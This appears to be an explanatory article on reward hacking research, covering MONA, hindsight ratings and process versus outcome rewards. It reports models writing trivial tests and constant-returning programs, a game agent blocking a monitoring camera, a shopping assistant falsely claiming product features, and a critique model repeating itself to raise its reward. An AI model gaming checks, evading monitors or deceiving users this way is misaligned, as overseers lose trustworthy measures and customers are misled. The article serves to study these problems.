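After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model cheated consistently. When asked for a function that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. It then submitted a function that returned the list unchanged. Leaving out the sorting saved eight characters, worth 0.016 in reward. Later it settled on programs that returned a constant, with ten identical tests that expected that constant. The model trained with MONA sorted the list.

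Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training produced a higher measured reward than MONA, but its programs did badly on the hidden tests. MONA's programs did better on those tests, so an overseer who could see only the measured reward would have picked the wrong model.

Hints of the problem appeared before it was visible in the reward curves. One task asked for a function that capitalises the first and last letter of every word. After 300 to 400 steps, the ordinarily trained model tested the function only on single words and an empty string, while the MONA model also tested it on whole sentences. Both models got some of the expected answers wrong.

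Gemini already solved such problems well, so the researchers made room for improvement by telling it that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. They acknowledge that this probably affected how it explored and learned. In early versions of the task, the model seldom tried to cheat, and both kinds of training produced honest programs. The experiment therefore shows what each method does once a model has started trying to cheat, but not how often models will start.

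### Blocking the camera

The second task, Camera Dropbox, is a game on a 4-by-4 grid, simple enough to study longer sequences of steps. The agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole in the corner. A camera monitors the hole, and the game ends when the camera detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per move, and a game lasts at most 50 moves. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, the game doesn't end after the first box goes in, and the agent can push in both.

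Suppose the honest solution takes 6 moves and the trick takes 15. The honest agent scores 0.94 and the cheating agent scores 1.85. The researchers' intended scoring, which the agent never saw, subtracted a point for the second box, so it would give the cheating agent −0.15.

Farquhar and colleagues calculated the forecasts as the points that a player behaving as intended could expect from each position. Blocking the camera earns no immediate points and doesn't help such a player, so MONA gives an agent no incentive to do it. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the rates from Farquhar and colleagues' released data on neural-network agents. After ordinary training, agents hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. After MONA with perfect forecasts, they never hacked it and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. These percentages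 describe the trained agents' behavior, not the share of training runs that went wrong.

MONA might have worked only because its agents never came across the trick. One experiment tested this by starting training from an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA removed the habit in about as many steps as it took to train a new agent from scratch, which is good evidence that MONA changes the incentive itself.

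The experiments also varied how far ahead the agent looked and how accurate the forecasts were. Looking further ahead made the agent more likely to find the trick of blocking the camera. With poor forecasts, it had to look further ahead to do the job well, but even with a lot of noise, it did well without cheating when it looked a moderate distance ahead. With no forecasts, it needed to look further ahead to learn the task, though it cheated less than with very noisy ones. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, the agent could safely look further ahead. A real developer wouldn't know how complicated the easiest trick is, so she would have to guess conservatively how far ahead the agent could safely look.

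The perfect forecasts came from a player who already knew the intended solution. The experiment shows that MONA works when the overseer's forecasts are right, but a developer who could compute such forecasts would have little need to train an AI.

The earlier finding that a model can game ratings based on consequences comes from a third task, about loan applications. The researchers computed approval from simulated outcomes, but training still looked only one step ahead. The finding supports the order of the table, though only for one task and one kind of simulation. Another experiment, in which two agents bid in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach the bidders to collude and MONA to prevent it, but the bidders ended up competing under both.

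### When a model supplies the approval

Real overseers can't calculate perfect forecasts, and a person can't rate millions of moves, so a developer would probably train another model to predict the ratings. Heath, an independent researcher, tried this in Camera Dropbox by training two simple statistical models on 512 or 2,048 sampled moves. One predicted the probability that the agent was behaving as intended, and the other the probability that it was hacking. The approval for a move was the first probability minus the second.

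| Training | Source of approval | Moves of training | Hacked the reward | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | About 1 million | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | Perfect forecasts | About 1 million | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA | Learned predictions, best run | 1,536 | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval never cheated, but it did the job in only about 12% of cases.

The fourth column of the table isn't a fair comparison, because the agents in the upper rows trained about 650 times as long as those in the lower rows, which had only 1,536 moves. A failed game lasts 50 moves, so that is about 31 failed games. An agent that has barely learned to push a box into a hole is unlikely to have discovered that it can block the camera first. The zero might mean that learned approval prevents hacking, that the approval was too weak to teach the agent anything, or just that training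 stopped too early. Heath raises these possibilities and adds that most of the results come from a single run.

Longer training would help tell these explanations apart, since the agent might then learn the task, learn the trick or continue to fail. Training an ordinary agent for the same 1,536 moves would also help. If it didn't cheat either, the absence of cheating couldn't be attributed to the approval.

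Heath's method has another limitation that more training wouldn't fix. One of its two models learns to recognise hacking from examples, so somebody has to know what hacking looks like. MONA's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't need to know. In Camera Dropbox the hack is obvious to the researcher, but it wouldn't be in the cases MONA was designed for.

### Why hindsight helped a shopping assistant

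*RLHS*, published in July 2026 in the computational linguistics volume Findings of the ACL, reports the opposite result. Ratings given after simulated consequences made an AI shopping assistant more honest. The assistant knew the features of three products, while the customer knew only what they needed, such as a television with 8K resolution. One version learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after a simulation had revealed whether the purchase met the need. A language model played both the customer and the rater during training. In one example, the first version falsely said that two televisions had 8K, and the second said that none did. The researchers then had 200 people use the two assistants. A purchase scored −1 if it didn't meet the need and up to 1 if it did, depending on price, and buying nothing scored 0. People who used the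 first version averaged −0.16 and regretted 64% of their decisions, while those who used the second averaged 0.43 and regretted 23%. Straight after the conversation, however, the two groups were about equally satisfied, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of reward hacking. A false claim about a television is a single-step hack, in which one answer misleads the customer and immediately earns a good rating. Hindsight exposes it because nothing the assistant says can change the television. But in the test-writing task, the AI's first step determines how well its second step appears to go, so an overseer who waited to see how many tests the program passed would give the easy tests the best rating.

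*RLHS* warns that a simple simulation may not be enough for complex, multi-stage situations, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can't stop an AI from telling users what they want to hear. For very capable systems, they would still rate actions in advance and use other methods against single-step hacks, such as giving the overseer better tools for judging answers. They argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect, but the equal satisfaction ratings in the shopping study suggest that customers won't always detect them.

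### Rating the steps of an argument

Researchers who train language models to reason have debated for years whether to use outcome rewards, which depend only on whether the final answer is correct, or process rewards, which are based on ratings of each step of the reasoning.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) compared feedback on reasoning steps (process) with feedback on final answers (outcome) for school maths problems. Both led to about the same proportion of wrong final answers, but with outcome feedback, right answers more often had faulty reasoning. The best system, which combined several methods, reduced the share of right answers with faulty reasoning to 3.4%, from a previous best of 14.0%. The paper recommends outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback otherwise. This condition for using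 outcome feedback is close to the one under which a principal can sell a risk-neutral agent the whole result.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) provided stronger evidence for process feedback. The researchers trained models to score solutions to harder maths problems, then had each model choose the best of 500 attempts. Models trained on ratings of individual steps chose better than models trained on outcomes, whatever the amount of training data. Part of the gap may come from the choice of problems, because wrong reasoning can easily lead to the right answer in this set, which makes checking only the final answer look worse. The researchers therefore preferred a different comparison, which also favoured process feedback.

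Choosing among 500 finished attempts is also a milder test of a rating than reinforcement learning, which gives a model many thousands of chances to find behavior that the rating rewards by mistake. The 2023 result shows that ratings of steps contain useful information, but not that they remain reliable when a model is trained to maximize them.

### Where the question stands in 2026

*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, describes outcome rewards as common in maths, coding, games and simulations, where a program can easily check the answer.

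According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an outcome reward gives a single verdict on a long argument, so it doesn't show which step made the difference. Process rewards do, but they take more work to collect and are easier to hack if badly specified.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) rates outcome rewards as easier to hack than process rewards, while *VeriGate* (2026) describes outcome rewards as hard to hack and warns that process rewards can be gamed, but they make different comparisons. The guide compares two kinds of learned model, one that judges final answers and one that judges steps. *VeriGate* compares a learned judge of steps with a trustworthy program that checks the final answer. Together, they suggest that whether a rating comes from a reliable check or a learned model's judgment matters more than whether it applies to the steps or the result.

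*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) follows this reasoning and replaces the learned judge of steps with automatic checks. Each building block of a program has rules for what kind of input and output it allows, and software checks every step against those rules. The checks need no human ratings of steps, but they can only catch errors that break the rules.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example of a hacked process reward. The researchers trained a model to critique answers, with a process reward for critiques that resembled those written by people. The reward first measured how many of the human points the model covered, so the model learned to write far too many critiques. The researchers then switched to a measure that also penalised irrelevant critiques. Late in training, the model started to repeat identical critiques, and its process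 reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The researchers responded by telling the judge to check for repetition, which does not prevent other ways of exploiting the reward.

Much of the recent work tries to combine the two kinds of reward. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) trains a judge of individual steps on a few human ratings and many final results. Results can also replace the ratings. It is often unclear whether an AI agent's individual action was right, so some researchers estimate the action's value from how the task turned out. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Actions*, likewise use hindsight to train language agents on long tasks.

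A process reward of this kind rates individual steps, but the ratings come from results. This makes it hindsight approval, which Farquhar and colleagues rule out. Even ratings that don't depend on results don't provide MONA's protection if training passes later rewards back to earlier steps. In the test-writing task, the ordinarily trained model received a separate rating for its tests and still learned to cheat.

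Rating each step doesn't remove single-step hacks either. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a learned judge scored each of a model's replies in a conversation with a simulated user, and the model's reward was the average score. The model's results on MindEval, a separate benchmark, improved at first and then declined while the judge's scores kept rising. The model used some of the same tricks it had learned when it wrote only one reply at a time, such as asking several questions at once. A model that can fool a judge with a single reply doesn't need to plan ahead. The experiment didn't test MONA, though, because the average shares credit among all the replies.
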